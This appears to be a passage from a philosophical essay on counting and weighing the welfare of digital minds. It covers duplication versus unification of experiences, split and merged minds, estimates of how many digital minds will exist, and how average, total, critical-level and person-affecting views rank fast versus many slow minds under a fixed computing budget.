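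Even someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, and tries to add up experiences without counting individuals, has to decide how many experiences two identical computers produce. The question hardly arises with humans, because each person has one body and no two people have the same thoughts for long. But a program can run on several machines at once, share a machine with other programs, or stop and resume somewhere else.

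### Does an exact copy add anything?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) names the two possible answers. According to Duplication, two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences that feel exactly alike. According to Unification, they share one experience. He distinguishes this question from how many persons there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two persons might share one.

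He defends Duplication partly through its ethical consequences. Suppose someone is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to avoid making it. He finds it farfetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, which he thinks quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were true, nobody could cause or prevent any pain, because every possible pain would already exist.

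Unification would also weaken scientific evidence. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe some observers wrongly measure 3.1 kelvin. We can trust our measurements because far more observers get the right figure than the wrong one. If Unification is true, each possible observation happens exactly once, so the right figure would be no more common than the wrong one.

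Bostrom and Shulman's claim about running a program twice is a version of Duplication. They apply it both to two runs on the same computer and to runs on two similar computers.

In a mailing-list reply to the paper, Bruno (2008) called the argument from infinity "wishful thinking" and said that ethics still applies because some histories are more common than others, even if all of them occur. The researcher Tim Chan develops a similar idea in *What if exact copies don’t matter but future experiences still do?* He suggests that indistinguishable moments of experience all happen to the same "someone", who feels them once. On this view, we can change how often a moment of a given type leads to suffering. Torture wouldn't create a new kind of pain, but it would make people in the victim's situation more likely to end up in pain.

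This is a good answer to the argument from infinity, but it is less clear why we should accept Unification to begin with. Chan says he might not care about having exact copies, because he wouldn't notice them. But Slow doesn't notice most strangers either, and their pain still adds to the total.

Near-copies are also a problem for Unification. Suppose two copies are in the same agony, and then one of them sees a slightly different shade of grey. Under Unification, there are now two experiences instead of one, so the total pain has doubled even though the agony hasn't changed. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky worries that people could exploit this by splitting into a trillion copies that each look at a slightly different scene.

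Someone could instead reject the question. The post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a view on which the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so can't matter. The difficulty it raises for this view is that if one quantum outcome is twice as likely as another because twice as many copies of you will see it, and the number of copies can't matter, it is hard to see how the likelihood could matter. The post stresses that this is a simple picture meant to show the tension, not the many-worlds interpretation itself.

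### Pulling one computer apart

Bostrom tests whether the number of copies of a mind is well defined by imagining one computer being split into two. The computer is made of copper wires and runs a conscious mind and its simulated surroundings. He first imagines a plane that runs lengthwise through each wire and that no current happens to cross. He then replaces the plane with a thin sheet of insulation. Finally, he cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

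If Duplication is true, there is one stream of experience at the start and two at the end. The second stream must begin when the insulation goes in, because an imaginary plane can't make a difference and moving the halves apart only separates things that already work independently. Before the insulation goes in, current would flow around a block in the top half of a wire through the bottom half, whereas afterwards each half would respond only to its own inputs.

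The earlier example of sliced wires raised the question of whether the distance between the halves matters. On Bostrom's account it doesn't, because what counts is whether the halves can affect each other. An odd consequence, which he doesn't mention, is that an owner with thick enough wires could double a mind's pleasure or pain by insulating the halves from each other, without running any extra calculations. A fixed budget would then no longer buy a fixed number of subjective years. One could reply that the owner had been wasting the thick wires and has only stopped doing so.

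We could also add the insulation gradually, splitting one component at a time and rejoining its two halves before splitting the next. Each basic operation would then happen twice, but a single operation is far too simple to produce an experience. As the stretches of computation between splitting and rejoining get longer, one eventually becomes complex enough to produce an experience by itself. That part of the experience then exists twice and the rest only once.

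This would matter for computers that guard against faults by running the same program on three processors and comparing the results. If they compare after every operation, Bostrom's account implies one stream of experience. If they compare once a day, it implies three for most of the day. (The example applies his account and isn't his.)

Fractional amounts of experience arise when every component is slightly unreliable. A computer's logic gates might each give the correct output 99 per cent of the time and, on one run, all happen to be right. That run would produce a full experience if the gates were perfectly reliable, and none if their outputs were random, even if those outputs happened to match the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability in between. Part of it cannot disappear before the rest either, because all the gates are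 equally unreliable. He concludes that the whole experience can exist in a smaller quantity, such as 0.85. Imperfect insulation between two halves of a computer could similarly produce an amount between one and two.

Bostrom says that a pain whose quantity fell from 1 to 0.3 would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has it than when two people do. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that consciousness wouldn't fade if silicon chips gradually replaced someone's neurons, because the person would notice. Bostrom answers that the person would have nothing to notice if only the quantity fell. For the same reason, we couldn't find out what quantity of experience a digital mind has by asking it.

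One could instead say that there is no fact about whether such a computer has one experience or two. Bostrom replies that fractions would then be a useful way to make a vague concept precise. A utilitarian sum would multiply a mind's influence by its quantity. If equal stretches of subjective time get equal weight, a mind with *s* = 1000 and a quantity of 0.85 would have an influence of 850.

Unreliable gates are unlikely to affect a real total, though, because if each operation is 99 per cent reliable, the chance of getting a million right in a row is about one in 10⁴³⁶⁵. Partly connected computers seem a more realistic source of fractions.

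### Two minds that become one

Chan argues that merging causes trouble for utilitarians even when everyone agrees how many minds there are. He compares two outcomes. In one, everybody dies except one person, who goes on to suffer extremely. In the other, everybody merges into a single mind that goes through exactly the same suffering. The experiences are the same in both cases, so the utilitarian sum is the same too. Chan thinks the merger is much worse, because everybody goes on to suffer instead of just one person. He reports that the philosopher Tim Campbell had already described a similar case, in which 1,000 people merge into one being who suffers.

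Chan's solution, which he calls Markov utilitarianism, starts from how people care about their own futures. The value of an experience *t* includes how it feels and what is likely to come next:

V(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ × Σ P(*t* → *t*′) × V(*t*′)

Here *r*(*t*) is how good experience *t* feels, P(*t* → *t*′) is the chance that *t*′ comes next, and γ is a discount factor that, if below 1, gives later experiences less weight. The total is the sum of V over all qualitatively different experiences, counting each once.

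Suppose 1,000 people feel neutral now, the suffering is a single experience worth −100, and γ is 1. If one person goes on alone, the suffering adds −100 and that person's present moment adds another −100, for a total of −200. If everyone merges, each of the 1,000 present moments adds −100, and the total is −100,100. The ordinary sum is −100 either way. (The numbers are an illustration of Chan's formula.)

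One worry is that a mind could split and merge a thousand times, creating 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths to the same future. Chan answers that when a mind splits, the copies share its future between them, so the chances at each step still add up to one. Each brief copy counts as an experience with its own future, but he says this adds only a little.

If someone splits into a thousand slightly different copies just before a good experience worth 100, and the copies then merge to enjoy it, each copy adds another 100 to the total. An owner could use this method to make almost any future count about a thousand times as much. That increase is small compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but it could still be large.

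The formula also treats fast minds strangely. Suppose a life consists of *N* different moments, each worth 1, and γ is 1. The first moment has a value of *N*, because the whole life is ahead of it, the second has a value of *N* − 1, and so on. The total is *N*(*N* + 1)/2. If each moment is one subjective day, Slow's year comes to 66,795 and Quick's to about 67 billion, or roughly a million times as much. This resembles the observer who draws a moment at random and then receives the whole life. A discount factor below 1 limits how far ahead each moment looks, and for long lives the ratio then falls towards 1000. (Both this result and the one about brief copies are derivations from the formula, and Chan doesn't discuss speed.)

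Some readers asked what it would mean to merge two very different people. Chan replies that he needs only two near-copies and a way to erase the difference between them. If technology could gradually turn very different people into near-copies, it could merge them too.

A stronger utilitarian reply is that merging might kill the people who merge. If so, none of the thousand people goes to hell, and only the new mind suffers there. Chan leans towards thinking that you continue wherever a later experience follows coherently from your present one, but his argument will not persuade people who think otherwise.

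Another option is to count people instead of experiences. Philosophers such as David Lewis have held that two people can share a body and mind for part of their lives, so the merged mind could be a thousand people. Adding up welfare person by person would then count its suffering a thousand times. But on the same view, someone who will split next year is already two people, so their headache today would count twice.

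### What to count in present AI systems

The same difficulty arises with existing software. *Can you be selfish without a self?*, a Stanford lecture, asks whether two requests to the same language model that differ only in their text are two agents. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) imagines one model on one cluster of processors that holds conversations for a hundred virtual friends. He counts a hundred because he counts what users interact with, not the hardware.

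Bostrom's test would probably give the same answer, if the conversations involve experience at all. Changing what one user writes wouldn't change the other conversations, so the computations are independent even though they use the same model. But if two users sent the same message and the company reused the first reply, there would be only one computation for both. (Neither Bostrom nor Shiller makes this comparison.)

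Shiller considers four things one might estimate about digital minds. The number of individuals is the most familiar, but software can be moved, cloned or forked, which makes individuals hard to count. The amount of computation avoids that problem, but one still has to explain what a given amount means. The amount of welfare may be what matters most ethically, but estimating it requires a theory of welfare and knowledge of how future systems will work. The fourth is how much digital minds affect society. He mainly counts individuals, defined by a role such as one user's friend or one company's employee.

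His definition of a digital mind relies on five visible traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to deal with an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. It doesn't require consciousness. Each trait is scored from 1 to 3, and a system's "mindedness" is the square of its total score divided by 225, so the maximum is 1. A virtual friend scores 0.87. The scores measure how much a system looks like a candidate for moral concern. He thinks digital minds are still largely hypothetical.

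Shiller makes two kinds of estimate. The demand estimate is based on predictions of how many people will adopt each possible use, such as friends, therapists and robot pets. The supply estimate is based on the projected growth of computing power for AI, and assumes that 0.01 per cent of this power goes to digital minds in the moderate case and 0.1 per cent in the optimistic one.

| Year | Demand, median | Demand, upper end of 95% range | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
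|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

The supply figures assume that a mind needs about as much computing power as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. If a mind needed a hundred times as much, the figures would be a hundredth as large. Shiller expects demand to be a tighter limit than supply.

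Headcounts like these are a poor measure of welfare. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so 100 million of them would be active for as many total hours as 3.6 million minds that ran constantly. He also gives an estimate that weights the number of minds by their active hours and their mindedness. The active hours are clock hours, so a utilitarian who counts subjective time would have to multiply by speed as well. This may change little for virtual friends, since Shiller sees no obvious reason for them to spend much more subjective time on a conversation than the human does.

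### Forecasting welfare without a rule for counting

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, tried to forecast welfare more directly. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. They considered giving respondents a rule for telling one mind from another, but couldn't find a suitable one and judged that most answers wouldn't depend much on it.

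For one question, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

| Humans matched | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
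| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or longer. One argument for fast growth was that by the time the first digital mind appears, there might be enough effective computing power to run a trillion of them, which would take 10²⁷ operations per second if each needs about 10¹⁵.

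Some respondents doubted that the question made sense. They questioned whether it is legitimate to add up different individuals' capacities for welfare, and whether a human's capacity can be compared with a digital mind's. Another doubt was that an individual's capacity depends on the most extreme happiness and suffering it could have, and we may not know those limits even for humans. Respondents also noted that fast minds wouldn't have a greater capacity if welfare depends on clock time.

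The lack of a counting rule may matter more than Caviola and Saad expected. One respondent thought it plausible that today's language models already have a large total capacity, spread over many brief moments. If each moment is a separate mind, they may all fall below the human threshold, in which case the survey would leave them out. If the moments belong to one mind, it might easily pass the threshold.

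The medians are weak evidence because, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, the survey probably attracted people who think digital minds are likely or important. Caviola and Saad give more weight to respondents' reasons than to the numbers.

### Sharing one vote

Shulman and Bostrom begin with a case about humans to support their rule that copiers share their voting power with their copies. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most clones. They argue that if the rule would be acceptable for humans, it may be acceptable for digital minds too.

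Applying the rule to welfare conflicts with another principle Bostrom and Shulman suggest, that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. They say the law could still limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies for practical reasons. A copy could therefore have only a thousandth of a vote while its migraine counts in full. Giving the migraine less weight would not relieve it, whereas dividing the vote does stop the copier from gaining power over other people.

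Under unification, a thousand copies together count as one only while they have exactly the same experience. Once their experiences differ, each counts fully, which is when vote-sharing would matter most.

Money is a harder case than votes or pain. If a thousand copies had to share one basic income, they might all be destitute because of a decision only the original made. Shulman and Bostrom mention that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. A similar bond for copying would make the person who creates the copies pay for their needs, without treating any copy's welfare as less important.

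Vote-sharing also needs a rule for merging. If copies divide a vote, a merged mind should presumably hold the combined votes of everyone who merged into it, or people who copied themselves would lose votes by recombining. Applied to welfare, the same rule would make the suffering of a mind merged from a thousand people count a thousand times, which fits Chan's judgement that the merger is far worse. But it would also give that mind's mild headache priority over equally bad headaches in 999 other people. (None of the sources extends vote-sharing to mergers.)

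## What happens when the number of minds is not fixed?

Even with a rule for counting minds, someone has to decide how many to run, and Harsanyi's theorems don't cover that decision. Greaves states both theorems for a population she assumes is finite and fixed, and sets aside questions about its size. When we applied them to Slow and Quick, both minds existed in every outcome, including those that went badly for one of them. But a hardware owner can also choose between outcomes that contain different minds.

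### Where the theorems need a fixed list

Suppose Slow already runs at *s* = 1, and an owner has 999 spare speed units for the coming year. The owner can leave the hardware idle, use it to raise Slow's speed to *s* = 1000, or run 999 new minds at human speed. Every mind has a welfare rate of 1 per subjective year. Either use of the hardware adds 999 good subjective years, at about the same cost.

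The aggregation theorem relies on unanimity about what is better for each individual. If subjective time counts, the speed-up is better for Slow and affects nobody else, so it is better than leaving the hardware idle. But we can't use unanimity to decide whether to run the new minds. Slow fares equally well with or without them, and we can't compare how well the new minds fare in the two cases because they don't exist if the hardware is idle.

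If we applied unanimity only to those who exist in both outcomes, running the new minds would be exactly as good as leaving the hardware idle, because both outcomes are equally good for Slow. The same would be true if the new minds had a welfare rate of 2 instead of 1. The two populations would therefore be equally good, even though the one with the higher rate is better for all 999 new minds.

Another option is to say that a good life is better for a mind than never existing, though many philosophers deny this. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, describe two views that utilitarians often hold together. The first is that a world with a single excellent life is better than an empty world, and the second is that existing can't be better or worse for anyone than not existing. Someone who holds both must accept that an outcome can be better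 overall without being better for anybody.

The impartial observer has a similar problem. The observer could turn out to be only one mind if the owner speeds up Slow, but any of a thousand if the owner runs the new minds. We can't compare these two lotteries until we decide whether the observer still has a chance of being one of the new minds when the owner doesn't run them.

### Who the observer might turn out to be

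Suppose the observer is certain to exist and equally likely to be any mind that does. The value of an outcome is then the average lifetime welfare:

(U₁ + … + Uₙ)/*n*

If the hardware stays idle, the average is 1. The speed-up raises it to 1000, while running 999 new minds leaves it at 1, so this observer sees no benefit in the new minds. According to McCarthy and colleagues, Harsanyi seems to have endorsed judging a person's prospects on the assumption that the person exists, in letters that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng reported in 1983.

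Now suppose that the observer is equally likely to be any mind on a fixed list of *N* possible minds, only *n* of which exist in a given outcome. If never existing has the value *c*, the observer expects

(1/*N*) × [U₁ + … + Uₙ + (*N* − *n*) × *c*]

which we can rewrite as

*c* + (1/*N*) × [(U₁ − *c*) + … + (Uₙ − *c*)]

Since *c* and *N* are the same for every outcome, only the sum in square brackets affects the ranking. If *c* is 0, the sum is total welfare, which is 1 with idle hardware and 1000 with either the speed-up or the new minds. If *c* is positive, a life adds value only when its welfare exceeds *c*, which makes *c* a critical level. At *c* = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 with idle hardware, 999.5 with the speed-up and 500 with the new minds.

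Critical-level views lie between the total and average views when they compare two populations with positive average welfare. If the critical level *c* is zero, the ranking agrees with the total view. If *c* equals the average welfare of one population, that population's sum is zero, and the other's sum is its number of lives multiplied by the difference between the averages. The second sum is positive exactly when the other population has the higher average, so the ranking agrees with the average view. As *c* rises from zero to this level, the order of the two populations can switch at most once, because each sum changes at a constant rate.

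The value of never existing, *c*, is hard to interpret from the observer's point of view. If *c* is 0.5, never existing is as good as six good months at human speed and better than four good months. Few people would accept that as a claim about what is good for someone. A critical level makes more sense as a claim about when an extra life improves the world, but then we need an argument for it that doesn't rely on what the observer would prefer.

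### A theorem with a critical level

In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003) extend the aggregation theorem to populations of varying size without giving non-existence a utility. They measure welfare over a whole life and set zero at a neutral life, which is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. The options they compare are uncertain, so a person may exist in some outcomes of an option but not others. They think it makes no sense to give such a person an expected utility, so they apply unanimity only when everyone who might exist is certain to exist.

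For populations of the same size, they derive an unweighted sum of expected welfare. The sum is unweighted because they assume from the start that welfare can be compared between people and that it doesn't matter who has which level. They also assume that each person's expected utility is that person's expected welfare, the assumption Harsanyi's critics dispute.

To compare populations of different sizes, they add a critical-level principle. It states that there is some fixed level of lifetime welfare, zero or higher, at which adding a person never changes how two options compare. In their example, one person has a welfare of 10 in one state of the world and 20 in another. A second person has 12 in the first state and doesn't exist in the second. We can fill the gap by adding the second person to the second state at the critical level, and the new option is exactly as good as the old one.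 Both people are now certain to exist, so the theorem for a fixed population applies. Filling every gap in this way leads to the rule

W = expected value of [(U₁ − *α*) + … + (Uₙ − *α*)]

where *α* is the critical level.

The theorem doesn't determine *α*, and the choice can matter a great deal. Blackorby and colleagues imagine an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth. If nobody acts, 10 billion people will ever live, with an average welfare of 50. An expensive attempt to divert the asteroid has an even chance of success. Success would mean 20 billion people with an average of 40, and failure would mean 10 billion with an average of 35. The attempt is better if

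½ × 20(40 − *α*) + ½ × 10(35 − *α*) > 10(50 − *α*)

which is true only if *α* is below 15. A total utilitarian would try to save the planet, and someone with a critical level of 20 would let the asteroid hit.

Blackorby and colleagues also start from a weaker principle, which lets the critical level depend on both how many people exist and how well off they are. They prove that it can depend only on the number of people. Their other assumptions imply that the critical level changes linearly with average welfare. Since average welfare can be any number, any nonzero slope would make the critical level negative for some population. They rule out negative levels because adding a life that is bad for the person living it could then count as an improvement. The slope must therefore be zero.

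This excludes the average view, on which the critical level is the average welfare of those who already exist. A fast mind shows why someone might want to exclude it. Suppose Quick suffers all year at a welfare rate of −1, which gives a lifetime welfare of −1000. If the owner also ran 999 minds like Slow that suffered at the same rate, the average would rise from −1000 to about −2. On the average view, creating 999 miserable minds would make things much better. (Blackorby and colleagues don't discuss speed, so this example and the next result are derivations.)

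Their result also affects how to divide a fixed computing budget. Let *A*(*n*) be the sum of the critical levels for the first *n* minds. A population's value is its total welfare minus *A*(*n*), and *A*(*n*) never falls as *n* grows. If subjective time counts, total welfare is the same however the owner divides the budget, so one fast mind is always at least as good as many slow ones, and strictly better if the critical level for any of the additional minds is above zero.

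Like Harsanyi's original theorem, this one leaves the measure of time open.

### Non-existence as one more possibility

McCarthy and colleagues instead treat non-existence as one more state a person can be in. They begin with a single ranking of the prospects an individual might face, which already settles how a year as Quick compares with a year as Slow. This ranking need not satisfy expected-utility theory and can leave some prospects incomparable.

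They connect it to the overall ranking with three axioms. If every individual faces the same chances in two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good. If everyone in a group faces the same prospect, and nobody outside the group exists, improving that prospect improves the lottery. And swapping people's places in one branch of a lottery, while the other branches stay the same, doesn't change how good the lottery is.

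At most one overall ranking satisfies these axioms. To compare two lotteries under it, we list everyone who might exist in either one and imagine having an equal chance of being each of them. The lottery that gives us the better prospect is better overall. This is the same method as the observer with a list of possible minds, except that the equal chance now follows from the axioms. McCarthy and colleagues say it is far from obvious how to interpret a veil of ignorance when the population can vary, and they regard their theorem as support for one specific version.

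The list can include people who will never exist, so its length must not affect the result. McCarthy and colleagues therefore also need the individual ranking to keep two prospects in the same order when the same chance of non-existence is added to both. They argue that this requirement is weak because it fits any view about whether existing is better than not existing. Someone who strongly objected to it could instead conclude that no acceptable ranking satisfies all three axioms.

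The overall ranking depends on where each individual's ranking places non-existence. If non-existence has a utility on the same scale as lives, and individuals follow expected-utility theory, the result is a total or critical-level view. If we judge a prospect only by what happens when the person exists, the result is an average view. If we treat non-existence as incomparable with every life, we can compare prospects only when they have the same expected number of people. Then the speed-up is still better than leaving the hardware idle, and running the new minds is incomparable with both, which is close to the result we got from unanimity.

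"Average welfare" turns out to be ambiguous when the size of the population is uncertain. Suppose a fair coin determines whether there will be one mind with a welfare of 0 or two minds with 12 each, and that the first mind exists either way. The expected total is 12 and the expected number of minds is 1.5, so dividing one by the other gives 8. If we instead take the average within each outcome and then find its expected value, we get 6. If we work out what each mind can expect given that it exists, and then average across minds, we get 9. McCarthy and colleagues show that only the method that gives 8 satisfies their axioms. (The figure of 12 replaces an unknown in their example.)

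Letting the population vary can also make it easier to defend adding up welfare. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives a family of rules without assuming expected-utility theory. The simplest of these rules is expected total welfare. The proof for a variable population avoids a contentious assumption that the proof for a fixed population needs. So a variable population doesn't undermine Harsanyi's approach, but it requires a decision about what an extra life is worth.

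### Three ways to spend the same budget

The views differ most clearly when the owner can choose the whole population. Suppose nobody exists yet, and a budget of 1000 speed units will last for one calendar year. All the minds have a welfare rate of 1 for each unit of whichever time we count, and each exists only for that year. (The table applies the different views to this budget and doesn't come from the sources.)

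| How to value the population | 1 mind at *s* = 1000 | 10 minds at *s* = 100 | 1000 minds at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, subjective time | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Average per life, subjective time | 1000 | 100 | 1 |
| Critical level of 0.5 per life, subjective time | 999.5 | 995 | 500 |
| Critical level of 0.5 per subjective year | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total, clock time | 1 | 10 | 1000 |

On the total view in subjective time, the owner has no reason to prefer one population to another. On the average view, the owner should give all the hardware to one mind, even if that lowers total welfare. If communication between processors wasted a tenth of the hardware, one mind at *s* = 900 would still be nine times as good on this view as ten minds at *s* = 100.

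The average view also makes it harder to justify creating humans. If the only existing mind has a lifetime welfare of 1000, adding a human who lives for 80 equally good years lowers the average to 540. A single fast mind could therefore make every human birth count as a change for the worse, even though the human has a good life and the fast mind loses nothing.

A critical level per life also favours fewer minds, but less strongly. Each extra mind lowers the total by 0.5, so the owner's total is only 4.5 lower with ten minds than with one, and 499.5 lower with a thousand. The reduction depends on the critical level, which has no obvious value.

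A critical level per subjective year conflicts with unanimity, though it might appeal to someone who wants to favour neither fast nor slow minds. Suppose an existing mind has a welfare rate of 0.3 per subjective year and moves from *s* = 1 to *s* = 1000. Its lifetime welfare rises from 0.3 to 300, so the change is good for the mind and affects nobody else. But after 0.5 is subtracted for each subjective year, the value of the outcome falls from −0.2 to −200.

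We can combine both kinds of critical level in one rule. Suppose each life adds

*U* − *a* − *b* × (subjective years lived)

to the total. When the owner splits the budget, total welfare and total subjective years stay the same, so the split makes no difference only if *a* = 0. If *b* is positive, extra years can be good for a mind and still make the outcome worse. If *b* is negative, slightly bad years can make the outcome better. Unanimity therefore requires *b* = 0. Among rules of this form, only the total view respects unanimity and treats every division of the budget alike.

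### Clock time and ever slower minds

Counting by the clock fails the splitting test, so the owner gains by running more, slower minds. With Hanson's middle estimate for the cost of memory, the number of minds that 1000 speed units can support approaches ten trillion as the minds' speed falls towards zero. If each mind has a good calendar year however slowly it runs, total welfare approaches ten trillion too. At zero speed the minds would be frozen, and hardly anyone would call a frozen year a good one. So there is no best speed, because the owner can always raise the total by running more minds more slowly without stopping them.

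This result is awkward for anyone who measures welfare by clock time, but it depends on several assumptions, any of which they could reject. One is that a mind has the same amount of welfare per calendar year at every speed. They could deny this for minds that take turns on one processor and feel nothing while they wait, because a thousand such minds together have no more welfare than one mind that uses the processor constantly. But this doesn't help if each mind runs constantly on its own small processor.

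A defender of clock time could also average welfare across lives instead of adding it. Measured in clock time, average welfare per life is 1 in all three populations, so the owner would gain nothing by splitting the budget. But this brings back the problems of the average view, including that it favors adding miserable minds when the existing minds are even worse off on average.

A critical level is less useful here. With a level of 0.5 per life, the three populations have values of 0.5, 5 and 500, so the population of the slowest minds still has the highest value. With a level of 10, adding any one-year mind would make things worse, while adding a human who lives for 80 good years would not. But the owner could also run each slow mind for 80 calendar years. Measured by clock time, it would then have as much welfare as the human, even if it did less than a second of thinking.

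Someone could instead accept the conclusion and hold that each of the trillions of minds enjoys a full year of good experience, however little it thinks. This view is consistent, but people who already doubted that slowing a pleasure down makes it better will probably doubt it more.

### Many short lives

Even when welfare is counted in subjective time, the total view implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives there is a better, much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. This follows because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any given large amount.

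The computing budget produces a similar case. One mind at *s* = 1000 has the same total welfare as a thousand minds at *s* = 1, so 1001 slow minds would be slightly better. If the owner instead ran 366,000 minds for one subjective day each, total welfare would be about 1003, compared with 1000 for the fast mind.

The lives in the repugnant conclusion are usually poor in quality. Here each moment is as good as any moment in the fast mind's life, and the lives contain little welfare only because they are short. Some people may find that less repugnant, but they might still object that the owner has created hundreds of thousands of minds that could have lived much longer.

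Shulman and Bostrom worry that, following ordinary software practice, a company might keep deleting old digital minds and replacing them with newer ones. Many minds would then be psychologically mature when they started and die soon afterwards. They suggest that if dying young is a serious loss, such minds might have an especially strong claim to resources to extend their lives. They add that if death is bad in itself, fast turnover also means more of this harm per year lived.

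If every mind dies, counting each death as a harm of 0.5 gives the same figures as a critical level of 0.5 per life. But someone who objects to the deaths should subtract nothing if the owner keeps all the minds running, whereas a critical level is subtracted for every mind that exists, whether or not it dies.

McCarthy and colleagues translate the repugnant conclusion into a choice for one individual. Under their axioms, it means that a guaranteed life barely worth living is better than some chance of an excellent life and otherwise never existing. Applied to speed, this might be a choice between one good year for certain and a 1 in 2000 chance of a thousand good years. The gamble has an expected value of half a good year, so the certain year is better on the total view. The conclusion seems less repugnant in this form, because many people would take the certain year. But the translation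 requires comparing a life with never existing, so someone who denies that we can make this comparison can reject it.

Another way to avoid the conclusion is to set a critical level above the welfare of a life barely worth living. But creating someone with a short, good life can then make the world worse. At a level of 0.5, this would be true of a mind that would enjoy four subjective months and nothing else.

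On another view, no number of barely good lives can outweigh one excellent life. McCarthy and colleagues show that this is compatible with their axioms if we give up the assumption that every difference in welfare is finite compared with every other. But the view is hard to apply to minds that run at different speeds, because we can shorten a life gradually. Suppose we start with a thousand-year life and remove one subjective year at a time until one year is left. If at every step some number of the shorter lives could match one life a year longer, we could multiply those numbers together to find how many one-year lives match the thousand-year life. So if no number of one-year lives can match it, then at one or more of the 999 steps, no number of the shorter lives can match a single life that is only one year longer.

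McCarthy and colleagues also describe a view with a neutral range. In their example, lives with a welfare between −10 and 10 are incomparable with non-existence. A population of excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100, is then better than a population of up to ten times as many lives with a welfare of 1. If the second population is larger than that, the two are incomparable, so the second never becomes better, however large it is.

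Suppose the neutral range for the computing budget runs from −0.5 to 0.5. One population is then better than another only if it does at least as well at both ends of the range and better at one.

| Critical level per life | 1 mind at *s* = 1000 | 10 minds at *s* = 100 | 1000 minds at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1000.5 | 1005 | 1500 |
| 0.5 | 999.5 | 995 | 500 |

Running more minds is better if the neutral level is at one end of the range and worse if it is at the other, so the owner can't rank the three populations. The same is true of any neutral range around zero when total welfare is constant. This avoids the repugnant conclusion but doesn't help the owner decide how many minds to run.

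### Giving the speed to someone who already exists

Some people think we have no moral reason to create happy minds. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Such views, which philosophers call person-affecting, judge outcomes by how they affect particular individuals. On a strict version, only individuals who already exist count.

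On the strict version, the owner with 999 spare speed units should give them to Slow. If subjective time counts, the speed-up gives Slow 999 more good years. Creating 999 other minds benefits nobody who exists now. Shulman and Bostrom single out speed for this reason, because minds that already exist can receive the gains from it. Rapid copying, by contrast, produces most of its welfare in new minds. (If the copies are really the same person as the original, even this difference disappears.)

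Speed therefore weakens one way of protecting humans from super-beneficiaries. Someone with a person-affecting view can deny that we should create such beings, and can add that creating them would be wrong if they would harm existing people. But the problem returns if even one emulation already exists at human speed. With a thousand times as much hardware, it could run faster and gain about a thousand times as much life, without anyone new coming into existence.

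The measure of time matters even more here than on the total view. If we measure welfare by clock time, the speed-up doesn't make Slow better off, and the new minds don't count before they exist. A strict person-affecting view then gives the owner no reason to turn on the spare hardware, unless Slow or someone else can use what it produces.

Few people accept the strict version. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They expect weaker versions, such as one that gives extra weight to existing people, to have more appeal. If Slow's additional years counted double, the speed-up would be worth 1998 and the new minds 999. The owner should then help Slow unless the same hardware could support at least twice as many good years for new minds.

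On some other versions, we have strong reasons not to create bad lives but no reason to create good ones. It would then be especially important not to create a fast mind in misery. Shulman and Bostrom mention another version, on which we must keep the total welfare of the future above zero. This could mean creating happy minds to offset the suffering of others, but speeding up an existing happy mind would offset a thousand years of misery just as well.

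Shulman and Bostrom also consider someone who is unsure which view of population is right. They say that some ways of handling this uncertainty might lead us to devote everything to super-beneficiaries even if we thought this was probably a mistake. They find it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we thought super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of them.

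The owner's choice between speeding up Slow and creating the new minds is easier than that, at least if subjective time is the right measure. Speeding up Slow is better on the average view, on person-affecting views and on views that set a positive critical level for each life, and the two options tie on the total view. Someone unsure which of these four views is correct could safely choose the speed-up, as long as Slow's thousandth year would be as good as the first. If later years are worth less, as Chappell suggests, the total view favours the new minds. It also favours them if clock time is the right measure, because the new minds then add 999 good years and the speed-up adds none.
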